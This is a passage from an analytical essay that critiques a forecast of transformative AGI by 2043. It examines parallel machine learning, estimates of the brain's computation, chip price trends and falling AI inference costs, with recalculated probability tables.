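- Many machines could practise in the real world at once and update a model that they all share.

The 40% is the chance that one of these, or something else, works well enough and soon enough for nearly all jobs. They say it may be an overestimate.

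AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned quickly by playing against itself. In chess it played 44 million games in nine hours. It reached superhuman strength after about 20 million games and four hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero learned this fast because a computer can play a whole game with little computation and a simple rule decides who has won.

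AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second, which no program could do one game at a time. The games ran in parallel, and only the updates to the model were sequential. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count AlphaZero as a success for sequential learning, but it is also evidence that machines can avoid the delay of practicing one attempt after another, at least when practice costs almost nothing.

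### Thousands of learners at once

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), objected that parallel practice is already the normal way to train machines. Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system at once. If a 10,000-fold increase in practice cut serial time by only a factor of ten, thirty years would become three. He thought even this was far too cautious. Extrapolating from existing methods, he estimated that a machine would need about 10,000 successive episodes, with a huge number of copies practising during each. At an hour per episode, that is 10,000 hours, or about 1.1 years.

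He also argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and a new one, such as driving, in tens of hours, because they build on what they can already do. He added that a machine that thought ten times as fast as a person could go through twenty years of research experience in two, without any parallel practice. Evolution had no way to pool the experience of thousands of bodies in one brain, so children's slow learning is no evidence about how well pooling works.

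Whether 10,000 copies can save so much time depends on how training works. The developer uses each example to calculate a small change to the model's settings. The best change would be the average over every possible example, but computing that would take far too long, so the developer averages over a sample, called a batch. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and doubling the batch lets the developer change the settings by almost twice as much in each step. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch again uses more computation with almost no benefit.

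McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple relation between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples, E, that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that would be enough with unlimited examples, and E_min is the fewest examples that would be enough with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

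Suppose a job takes at least 5,000 steps and at least 50 million practice episodes of one hour each. The critical batch size is then 10,000, and the formula gives these results:

| Copies practising at once | Successive one-hour rounds | Serial time | Total hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 5,700 years | 50 million |
| 1,000 | 55,000 | 6.3 years | 55 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 years | 100 million |
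| 100,000 | 5,500 | 7.5 months | 550 million |
| 1 million | 5,050 | 6.9 months | 5 billion |

The row for 10,000 copies matches Christiano's 1.1 years. Going from one copy to 1,000 saves thousands of years and requires 10% more practice, but going from 100,000 to a million saves less than three weeks and requires nine times as much practice. No number of copies can bring the time below 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

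### How large the useful batch is

McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes ranging from 20 for a small program that compressed pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million for one that played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. Harder tasks tended to have larger critical batch sizes, and the size often grew tenfold or more during a single training run. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) concluded that increasingly large batches would probably become useful, which would remove one possible limit on the growth of AI.

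Later work supports the idea of a critical batch size, but not the shortcut McCandlish and colleagues used to predict it from how much the training signal varies between examples. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly. They took saved copies of two language models from different points in training and continued each for two billion tokens at several batch sizes, to find the largest that did not harm training. That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The older shortcut gave estimates several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with small batches and doubling the size twice, the team trained a model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps.

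Bigger training runs will still need more steps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, not on the size of the model. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) predicts that it grows roughly as the sixth root of training computation. A run with a million times the computation could therefore use batches only about ten times as large. If it also used a thousand times the data, it would need about a hundred times as many steps. No single figure applies to every run, because the useful amount of parallel work varies with the task, the training method, how carefully engineers tune it and the quality they want, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes.

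Christiano's more cautious claim, that 10,000 copies could cut serial time by a factor of ten, requires a critical batch size of only about nine, which is smaller than any that McCandlish and colleagues measured. But they measured it in images, tokens and moments of a game, and nobody has measured it in whole working days in an office or a kitchen.

The formula also shows why the soufflé example seems convincing. A good cook needs few soufflés, so her E_min is small. Suppose it is 100 and she needs at least 50 rounds. Her critical batch size is then two, and unlimited kitchens would cut her training only from 150 rounds to 50. The same factor of three would shorten a thirty-year education to ten years. Practising in parallel helps the learners that engineers build today far more, because they get much less out of each example. Applying the formula to people is only an analogy, since McCandlish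 and colleagues derived it for neural networks, but it suggests that a machine that learned exactly as people do would be the hardest kind to speed up with copies.

### When the feedback comes from the world

Sanders agreed with nearly all of Christiano's points about parallel learning, but they disagreed about the cost of practice. A computer can simulate and score a chess game, but it can do neither well for driving. Simulated streets leave out much of what happens on real ones, so companies send out fleets to drive millions of miles. Learning from collisions which actions are wrong would be far too expensive, so companies also pay test drivers and people who label recordings, and more chips would not remove these costs.

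Sanders gave the job of chief executive as another example. Companies very rarely hire one with less than two years of experience, however clever and well-read. Some of that may be prejudice, but an executive also has to build relationships with customers, suppliers and employees over years. Sanders suggested that an AI could shorten this by simulating how people would react, or by managing 1,000 companies and pooling what it learned. He found it harder to imagine a machine becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on thousands of children.

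In the worked example, 10,000 copies need 100 million hours of practice in total. If each hour with a robot and a supervisor cost $25, practice for one job would cost $2.5 billion. A company might pay that to automate driving, but few would pay it to automate restocking shelves.

The delay before feedback matters even more than the price. A machine that needs 10,000 successive episodes will take 1.1 years if each result arrives after an hour, 27 years if it arrives after a day, and 192 years if it arrives after a week. Christiano answered that almost any physical task gives rich feedback in well under an hour. This is convincing for baking a soufflé, where the cook soon sees whether it has risen, but less so for running a company, where a chief executive may wait years to find out whether a merger was wise. But a machine that already knew a great deal might need far fewer episodes, and 100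 weekly ones would take about two years.

Language models show that prior knowledge can help in this way. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, then turned it into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, partly by training it on about 800,000 worked examples. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning alone. In each round, the model produced 8,192 answers, 16 to each question, which DeepSeek used for 16 successive updates. If each answer took an hour, one worker would need almost a year of nonstop work to write them all, while 8,192 copies of the model running at once would finish in an hour.

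This is close to what Christiano described, and it also meets Sanders's condition, since a program can score answers to mathematics problems at almost no cost. It is weak evidence about jobs in which nobody can score an attempt cheaply. In robotics, engineers have used simulation instead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 2023 DeepMind project in which small robots learned to play football, mostly in an accurate simulation. The robots walked better than earlier ones of their type, but still often tripped on flat ground. A robot's body and the floor under it are also fairly easy to simulate compared with a customer's behavior.

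### What copying saves

Each new generation of people has to learn everything again. If a job takes 10,000 hours to learn, a million workers spend ten billion hours learning it. A machine could need 100 million hours, 10,000 times as many as one person, and still use a hundredth of the workers' total. A company could then copy the trained machine at little cost.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an AI with a high-school education that developers copy and send to study every college subject at once. The developers could then put hundreds of copies of a trained chemist to work in a drug company. None of the copies has to repeat the early years of schooling. However, the first chemist still has to get through school, college and graduate training in sequence. Copying greatly reduces the total cost of learning but does little to make the first trained worker available sooner.

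### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that a language model may start out better at a job than a new employee but does not improve with use as she does. The employee may contribute little in the first month and be very valuable after six, because she remembers corrections, learns what her manager likes and notices her own mistakes. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning, which means taking in new experience throughout a working life without losing old skills.

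Patel compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions for the model, to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play well the first time. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do.

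One reply is that much office work is more like following notes than playing the saxophone. A model that reads a complete file of past corrections before each task may do well enough without being retrained. Another is that developers can periodically retrain a model on what its copies have done. If 1,000 copies work for a month, together they collect 83 years of experience. Even if the model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, it will then have learned as much as one employee does in a month, and every copy will benefit. Patel himself expected such pooling to make AI much more valuable once machines could learn on the job.

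Pooling what many copies learn works for knowledge that many workplaces share, such as how to handle a tax form. It fails when only one copy sees the evidence for something, such as a particular client's dislike of long emails. A machine has to learn such things from a handful of examples, as people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly note that running more copies of an AI doesn't let it listen any faster when a manager explains how she wants the shelves restocked. But her explanation takes only minutes, and a model can keep her instructions on file.

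Patel's argument also adds an assumption to forecasts of early arrival that rely on test scores. A test measures what a model can do on its first day of work, so the forecast holds only if the model can learn the other skills on the job or the job doesn't require them.

### Driverless cars and radiology

By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling rides with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and it reported fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 statement that Waymo had worked on driverless cars for 14 years without matching human drivers is now out of date. Waymo's rival Cruise did worse, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi service in December 2024.

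Waymo's success shows that machines can learn a job whose feedback is slow and dangerous. But Waymo needed well over a decade, while a teenager learns to drive in months, which gives some support to Sanders. Christiano objected that cars are poor evidence for this step. The 40% is conditional on researchers already having algorithms that learn as well as people do, and Waymo's engineers did not have them. Their progress may have been slow because their algorithms learned poorly, and the 60% for algorithms already accounts for that possibility.

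Geoffrey Hinton based his 2016 prediction about radiology on the idea that a machine would get "a lot more experience" than any doctor. Machines did get more experience, but it was not enough, partly because a machine may need more examples of a rare disease than any hospital has. Some early test results were also inflated because scans of the same patient were in both the training data and the test. Regulators have since approved hundreds more tools, but in 2025 hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists. It is hard to judge how much of the continued demand is due to slow learning by machines, since law, habit and the other parts of a radiologist's job also protect it.

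### What the 40% implies

If the algorithms are equally likely to arrive at any point in the twenty years before 2043, and learning then takes 1.1 years, the machines have a 94% chance of being ready by 2043. That chance falls to 75% if learning takes five years and 40% if it takes twelve.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a later arrival, mainly because they think the hardware will not be ready until shortly before the deadline. If arrival is equally likely at any point in the last five years, the chance that learning finishes in time is 77% with Christiano's 1.1 years and 40% with three years. The 40% estimate therefore does not depend on machines needing thirty years to learn. It would also follow from a roughly even chance that Christiano is right, with learning taking more than five years otherwise.

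The evidence for fast parallel learning is strong where a computer can supply both the practice and the score, as it can for a growing share of programming, mathematics and games. But the forecast is about nearly all valuable work, including jobs where the score arrives late or has to come from a person. Sanders said he was open to a higher probability for this step, while his coauthor was more pessimistic. Raising it to 77% and leaving the other steps unchanged would increase the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 0.8%.

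## From the human brain to a cost per hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their 16% chance of inference below $25 an hour on their estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2023, renting about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s cost a dollar an hour, so matching the brain's computation would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

That is 10,000 to 100,000 times the target. The $25 also has to cover a robot body and a share of training, which might leave about $8 for inference, so they put the gap at five orders of magnitude or more. The gap can close if computation becomes cheaper or if an AGI needs less of it than a brain does.

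### Counting the brain's operations

Any FLOP/s figure for the brain is a conversion, because the brain does not work by multiplying decimal numbers. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send each other electrical pulses called spikes across junctions called synapses. In Bio Anchors, Cotra assumed about 10^15 synapses, each passing one spike a second, and counted one FLOP per spike. This gives 10^15 FLOP/s. In several calculations, she used ten times that figure as a margin.

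Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron processes its inputs even when it isn't firing. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, so they count 100 rounds of computation a second instead of one. They argue that counting only the times it fires is like measuring a computer file by counting its ones and ignoring its zeros. Cotra's 10^15 then becomes 10^20, and her 10^16 becomes 10^21.

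The factor of 1,000 comes from one experiment. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a pyramidal cell, the most common kind of neuron in the human brain. A network needed seven layers to predict the cell's own spikes to the millisecond from the spikes the cell received. ELSC, the researchers' institute at the Hebrew University, equates one such cell with 600 to 900 of the simple units in an artificial network (*In the Spotlight*).

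Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get two details of this experiment wrong. They say the network predicted laboratory recordings of a cell, but Beniaguev and colleagues used it to imitate a detailed computer model of one. They also say it has hundreds of thousands of parameters, while *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* counts 9.2 million in the published code. The higher parameter count supports their total. If each parameter requires one operation every millisecond, one neuron takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, and the brain's 10^11 neurons take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

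But a network that successfully imitates a neuron shows only how much computation is enough, and a smaller network might also succeed. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes one that does, with components that resemble those of a real neuron. It uses a few thousand parameters to match the spikes of a simulated pyramidal cell, again to the millisecond. Replacing 9.2 million parameters with 5,000 in the calculation above lowers the estimate for the whole brain to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly 2,000 times less. Parameter count is only a loose guide to the number of operations, so the new estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, but it would still be far below the original.

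The answer also depends on what the imitation has to reproduce. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes earlier work in which a two-layer network was enough to reproduce a cell's average firing rate. If the brain's abilities depend mostly on average rates, the computation needed to predict every spike is irrelevant. However, human cells may do more than rodent studies suggest. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the branches of a modelled human neuron can produce about 25 separate spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. That difference is less than a factor of two, which is small when the estimates in dispute differ by factors of a thousand.

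Imitating a part can also take far more computation than doing its job. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own count, Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has about 80,000 transistors for every operation it performs in a clock cycle. An engineer who did not understand the chip and simulated each transistor with one operation per cycle would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 80,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply, in effect, that a synapse would not need the hundreds of proteins it contains if it did something as simple as storing one number. Christiano found this unpersuasive because synapses have many other functions and constraints.

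Sanders denied that the estimate assumes an AGI must simulate neurons precisely, and he volunteered several reasons why it might be too high. A neuron's maximum firing rate overstates the information it sends, perhaps by a factor of ten. Somebody might find a smaller network that imitates a neuron. Imitating a piece of brain takes many artificial units, but imitating one artificial unit would probably take many synapses too. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the figure somewhat, and discussed a cut of one or two orders of magnitude.

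### Carlsmith's lower estimate

Joseph Carlsmith investigated the same question for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he writes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe his result as a range from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s and place their own figure at the top of it. Their description puts 10^15 at the bottom of his range, although it is close to his best guess.

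He relies most on an estimate of the compute needed to model the signals that cells send each other. He assumes that there are 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each cell spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each one, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith budgets separately for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that he, like Cotra, leaves it out. With 10^11 neurons, the top of that budget is also 10^17 FLOP/s. He calculates that the network of Beniaguev and colleagues could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and treats this as one of several reasons his range might be too low. He finds the reasons it might be too high more convincing. For example, groups of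 neurons often behave redundantly, so modelling each one may be unnecessary.

Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows a rough check. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer with that much power could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or about 10^19 if its circuits multiplied the way current chips do. A brain that did ordinary arithmetic at 10^21 FLOP/s would therefore have to be almost perfectly efficient. Brains do not do ordinary arithmetic, so this is not a strict limit. But Sanders said he did not believe they operate near it, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the computing power needed to match the brain is far below 10^21 FLOP/s.

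Carlsmith's number has weaknesses too. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that his experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. His number is also an estimate of how much computation would be enough with the right software, which might be very hard to create, whereas the forecast needs the amount that the first AGIs will actually use. The first working program for a task is rarely the most efficient one, so engineers could have algorithms for AGI and still need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s to run them.

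Memory might also affect the cost. An H100 supplies about 10^15 useful FLOP/s but has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would fill 1,250 H100s, which would cost more than $3,000 an hour at $2.50 each. But those chips could also perform the arithmetic for about 1,250 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and copies of one trained model can share its stored parameters. If the chips ran that many copies at once, the cost would fall to about $2.50 an hour per copy, plus the cost of the memory each copy needs for its own work.

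### The price of computation

The $2.50 is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of what a large customer would pay to rent an H100 for an hour. The lowest cloud price they found in May 2023 was $4.76. Nvidia advertises up to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s under ideal conditions, and they assume that real work gets a quarter of that, or 10^15 FLOP/s. At $2.50 an hour, this comes to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each dollar of hourly rent. Both assumptions make early AGI look somewhat more likely.

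They estimate future progress from past chips. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its H100 of 2023, computation per dollar rose by a factor of 2.1, or about 27% a year, close to the 26% a year that the research group Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021. They extend the 27% rate for fifteen years, leaving the last five before 2043 for manufacturing the chips in bulk, and get a 38-fold improvement. Over the full twenty years, the same rate would give an improvement of about 119-fold.

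They doubt that even this pace can last. Computation per dollar rose 4.1 times from the V100 of 2017 to the A100, about twice the gain from the A100 to the H100. They attribute the H100's roughly 3.2-fold speed increase over the A100 to three roughly equal sources: 50% denser transistors, a 40% faster clock, and 50% more operations per transistor per cycle. Clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s, and the chipmaker TSMC was forecasting much smaller gains in density. That leaves better design, which would contribute a factor of about seven by itself if it kept improving by 50% every three years.

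A new technology could escape these limits, but they give less than a 1% chance that one will replace the transistor worldwide in time. The six major improvements they looked at in the transistor and its manufacture took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production, so anything that will matter by 2043 should already exist in a laboratory.

Electricity sets another limit. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 uses about ten cents of electricity an hour. An AGI that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would run on a million H100s and use $100,000 of electricity an hour, so it would be thousands of times too expensive even if the chips were free. A hundred million such AGIs would use about as much power as the Earth receives from the sun. An AGI that needed only 10^16 FLOP/s would use $1 of electricity an hour, so power prices would hardly matter.

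Newer chips have changed the starting point only modestly. Nvidia rates its B200, which reached customers in quantity in 2025, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, up from about 10^15 for the H100. Maximum power rose from 700 to 1,000 watts, so the B200 does 2.3 times as much computation per chip but only 1.6 times as much per watt. The gain per watt from the A100 system to the H100 system was 1.8-fold. The gain per dollar depends on the rent. If a B200 rented for $2.50 an hour, the improvement since 2023 would match what a 27% yearly trend predicts for late 2026. At $5 an hour, it would offer barely more computation per dollar than the H100 did. The forecast already assumes the trend, so progress that keeps to it is no reason to change the 16%.

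### Rebuilding the 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think an AGI might need less computation than a brain or more. It might need less because it could do sums with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons, and an AGI in a call centre would not need a sense of smell. It might need more because early versions of a technology are usually crude, and engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis. They find these arguments hard to weigh, so they choose ten levels, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, and give each a 10% chance.

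For hardware, they give a 2% chance of no improvement in computation per dollar, 50% of a tenfold improvement, 40% of a hundredfold, 6% of a thousandfold and 2% of ten thousandfold. The average, taken in orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 36, almost the same as the trend. Ten levels of need and five of hardware make a grid of fifty combinations, and the table adds up the successful ones. The last column is calculated from their grid and does not appear in their essay.

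| Computation needed (10% chance each) | Cost per hour at 2023 prices | Chance if the cost must be below $25 | Chance if exactly $25 also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s or less | $25 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 10^17 | $250 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 10^19 | $25,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10^20 | $250,000 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10^21 to 10^25 or more (five levels) | $2.5 million or more | 0% | 0% |
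| **Total** | | **15.6%** | **25.6%** |

In the row for 10^17, a tenfold improvement lowers the cost from $250 to exactly $25, which isn't below $25, so only improvements of a hundredfold or more count. Their combined chance is 48%, and a tenth of that is 4.8%.

The borderline combinations are easy to overlook because the essay's grid rounds $25 to $30 and colours those cells as failures. But the essay describes the 16% as the chance that costs fall by "5 or more orders of magnitude". A fall from $2.5 million to $25 is exactly five orders of magnitude, so those cells should count as successes and the probability should be about 25%.

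Each level stands for a range of needs, so a cell marked $25 covers costs from about $8 to $80. If inference may cost up to $25, about half of each borderline cell should count, which gives roughly 21%. If inference may cost only $8, because the robot and the training have to fit within the same $25, almost none of each cell should count, which gives about 16%. Both readings are defensible, but the choice between them matters as much as a tenfold change in chip prices.

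Because the grid is evenly spaced, every tenfold fall in the brain figure moves all the levels down one row and adds ten percentage points. Making every hardware outcome ten times better has the same effect. The table, which is also arithmetic on the grid, shows what some changes would do if the cost must still be strictly below $25 and the other nine steps stay the same.

| Brain figure | Chance of cheap inference | Overall forecast |
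|---|---|---|
| As in the essay | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 times lower | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 times lower | 35.6% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 times lower, near Carlsmith's best guess | 65.6% | 1.6% |

Giving equal weight to the first and last rows yields about 41%. One critic of the essay estimated that including the authors' own uncertainty about the brain would double or triple the 16%. That seems fair, because the ten levels allow for an AGI needing more or less computation than a brain but treat the brain figure itself as known to within a factor of ten.

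Almost two-thirds of the 16% comes from the first level, at which an AGI needs no more than 10^16 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give this a 10% chance, while Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough in principle. Much of the disagreement about cost is about whether, by 2043, engineers will get close to what is possible in principle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge how much depends on this, and are at least 99% sure that if AGI at human cost exists by then, it will use far less computation than their figure for the brain.

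The first step, which gives algorithms a 60% chance, may already exclude the highest levels of compute. Sanders explained that the 60% is the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". At 2023 prices, 10^23 FLOP/s would cost $250 million an hour for each worker, which is hardly realistic. If the first step already excludes the top three levels, the remaining seven should each get about 14%, and the chance of cheap inference rises to 22%.

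If this step were certain and nothing else changed, the overall forecast would rise only to 2.5%. But anyone who lowers the estimate of the brain's computation should usually raise the 46% for chips and power too. Sanders thought the effect on later steps would be small because they already assume cheap inference. However, an AGI can be cheap because it needs little computation or because chips have improved enormously, and a lower brain estimate makes the first explanation more likely.

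### Seeing, walking and driving

Christiano was more sceptical of this calculation than of any other part of the essay. He argued that if the brain figure were a good guide to what machines need, matching the human visual cortex would take millions of times more computation than anybody had ever used. Yet machines already equalled people on a range of measurable visual tasks.

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that rate the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. If this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, it takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. If the whole brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s, that part performs 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, at least a million times as much as the network.

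The network is not as good as a person. Slightly altered images can fool it, and it does badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. To allow for this, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 10 to 1,000 times as much computation. Even with the largest allowance, the brain figure is at least 1,000 times what the machine needs. Scaling up from the network to the whole brain, he gets 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s with his middle assumptions and up to 3 × 10^17 with his most conservative ones. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", since nobody knows what share of the visual cortex recognises objects.

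Christiano made a similar argument about movement. Networks with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could control robots about as well as insects control their bodies. Conventional software, such as the kind Boston Dynamics used for its walking robots, seemed to control movement better than small animals do while using roughly one FLOP per synapse of the animal's brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the human brain works out to 100,000 to a million FLOP/s per synapse.

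Sanders replied that the brain figure was the middle of a distribution from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and that Christiano had mistaken it for a minimum. The figure described the first AGIs, which Sanders expected to be very inefficient, rather than the best possible ones. He agreed that AI was already far better than people at some tasks and would become better at more.

They tested this on driving. Christiano put the computers in self-driving cars at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Sanders supposed that driving takes 1% of the brain, or 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s on his estimate, and allowed four orders of magnitude on either side, which puts the cars at the very bottom of his range. He said that result would have surprised him but not stunned him. In 2023 the cars still struggled with heavy snow, unmapped roads and firefighters waving them around a burning vehicle, and he thought that handling these might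 take orders of magnitude more computation. Waymo's later growth weakens this reply, but serving chosen cities is still easier than driving anywhere a person can. Sanders also conceded that the essay should have modelled how quickly AGI would become more efficient, which depends on better algorithms.

One low result is compatible with a distribution this wide. It is more troubling that recognising pictures, walking and driving all came out near the bottom or below it, since about half of tasks should lie above the middle if the distribution is well centred. But these tasks are not a random sample. If a task needed 10^22 FLOP/s, no company could have afforded to automate it, so it could not appear on Christiano's list. The tasks machines can already do are bound to include a disproportionate number that need little compute, while transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable tasks, including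 those that need far more.

The examples therefore cannot show that a whole human worker would need as little as 10^15 FLOP/s, but they are evidence against 10^20 to 10^21 as the middle of the range, as is the much smaller model of a neuron. Lowering the brain figure by the one or two orders of magnitude that Sanders discussed would put the probability of this step between 26% and 36%, which seems easier to defend than 16%.

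## What has happened to the cost of using AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of a machine worker's cost on the human brain because no such worker existed in 2023. But customers already pay for AI to do some kinds of work, and their bills are another way to judge whether $25 an hour is realistic.

Developers usually quote the price of AI per million tokens. The cost per completed task includes every token a model uses to do a job, including those used in failed attempts. Dividing that cost by the hours a person would need for the same job gives the cost per hour of human work replaced, which is the figure to compare with $25.

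The price per token, the cost per task and the cost per hour of human work can move in different directions. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That is $1 per task and $1 per hour of human work. A new model costs $2 per million tokens, but it handles tasks that take a person five hours and uses ten million tokens on each because it reasons at length. The token price has fallen by 80%, but the cost per task has risen from $1 to $20 and the cost per hour of human work from $1 to $4.

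### The price per token

In a 2025 data insight, Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token had fallen for a fixed level of ability. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests), it took the score of a well-known model, found cheaper models that scored at least as well, and fitted a trend to their prices. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53%. Between these two models, the price fell about 27-fold a year. The fitted trend, which also uses the models in between, is a 40-fold fall a year.

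The price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. However, nobody observed a 900-fold drop. The steepest trend was for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, which became about 60 times cheaper in seven months. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a drop of almost 900-fold.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that this data insight is not ideal evidence. It does not count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and developers may have tuned cheap models for these tests or trained them on the questions.

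In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of ability and matched it to list prices across the market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the token price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Developers cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year, and nearly all of the saving came from new models that outperformed older ones at a similar price. Half of the total fall happened in two months when several such models appeared, and the price did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

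A fall of 40% a year is a drop by a factor of only 1.7, far below even the lowest of Epoch AI's rates. Zhu averaged over the market while Epoch AI followed the cheapest capable models, which could explain part of the gap. But when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, its price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The difference in dates may matter more, since Epoch AI's measurements stop in March 2025.

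### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. They did this because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it needs far more of them. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell among the best-value models.

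| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of the same score | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Contest mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in cost at five- to tenfold a year. The evidence is weakest for software, the closest of the three to paid work, where the estimate rests on 13 data points and its uncertainty interval includes a rise in costs. The rate also depended on how well the model had to perform. On the science questions, the cost of a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

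Over roughly the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models tend to score higher the more a customer spends on running them. Record scores therefore use a lot of tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the record score costs ten times as much. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending.

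Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task across the market and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. One version of the index rose by 36% a year, a second more than doubled and a third fell by 38%. These versions cover different months, and the margin of error for each includes both a rise and a fall. An earlier version of the paper included a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew it. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

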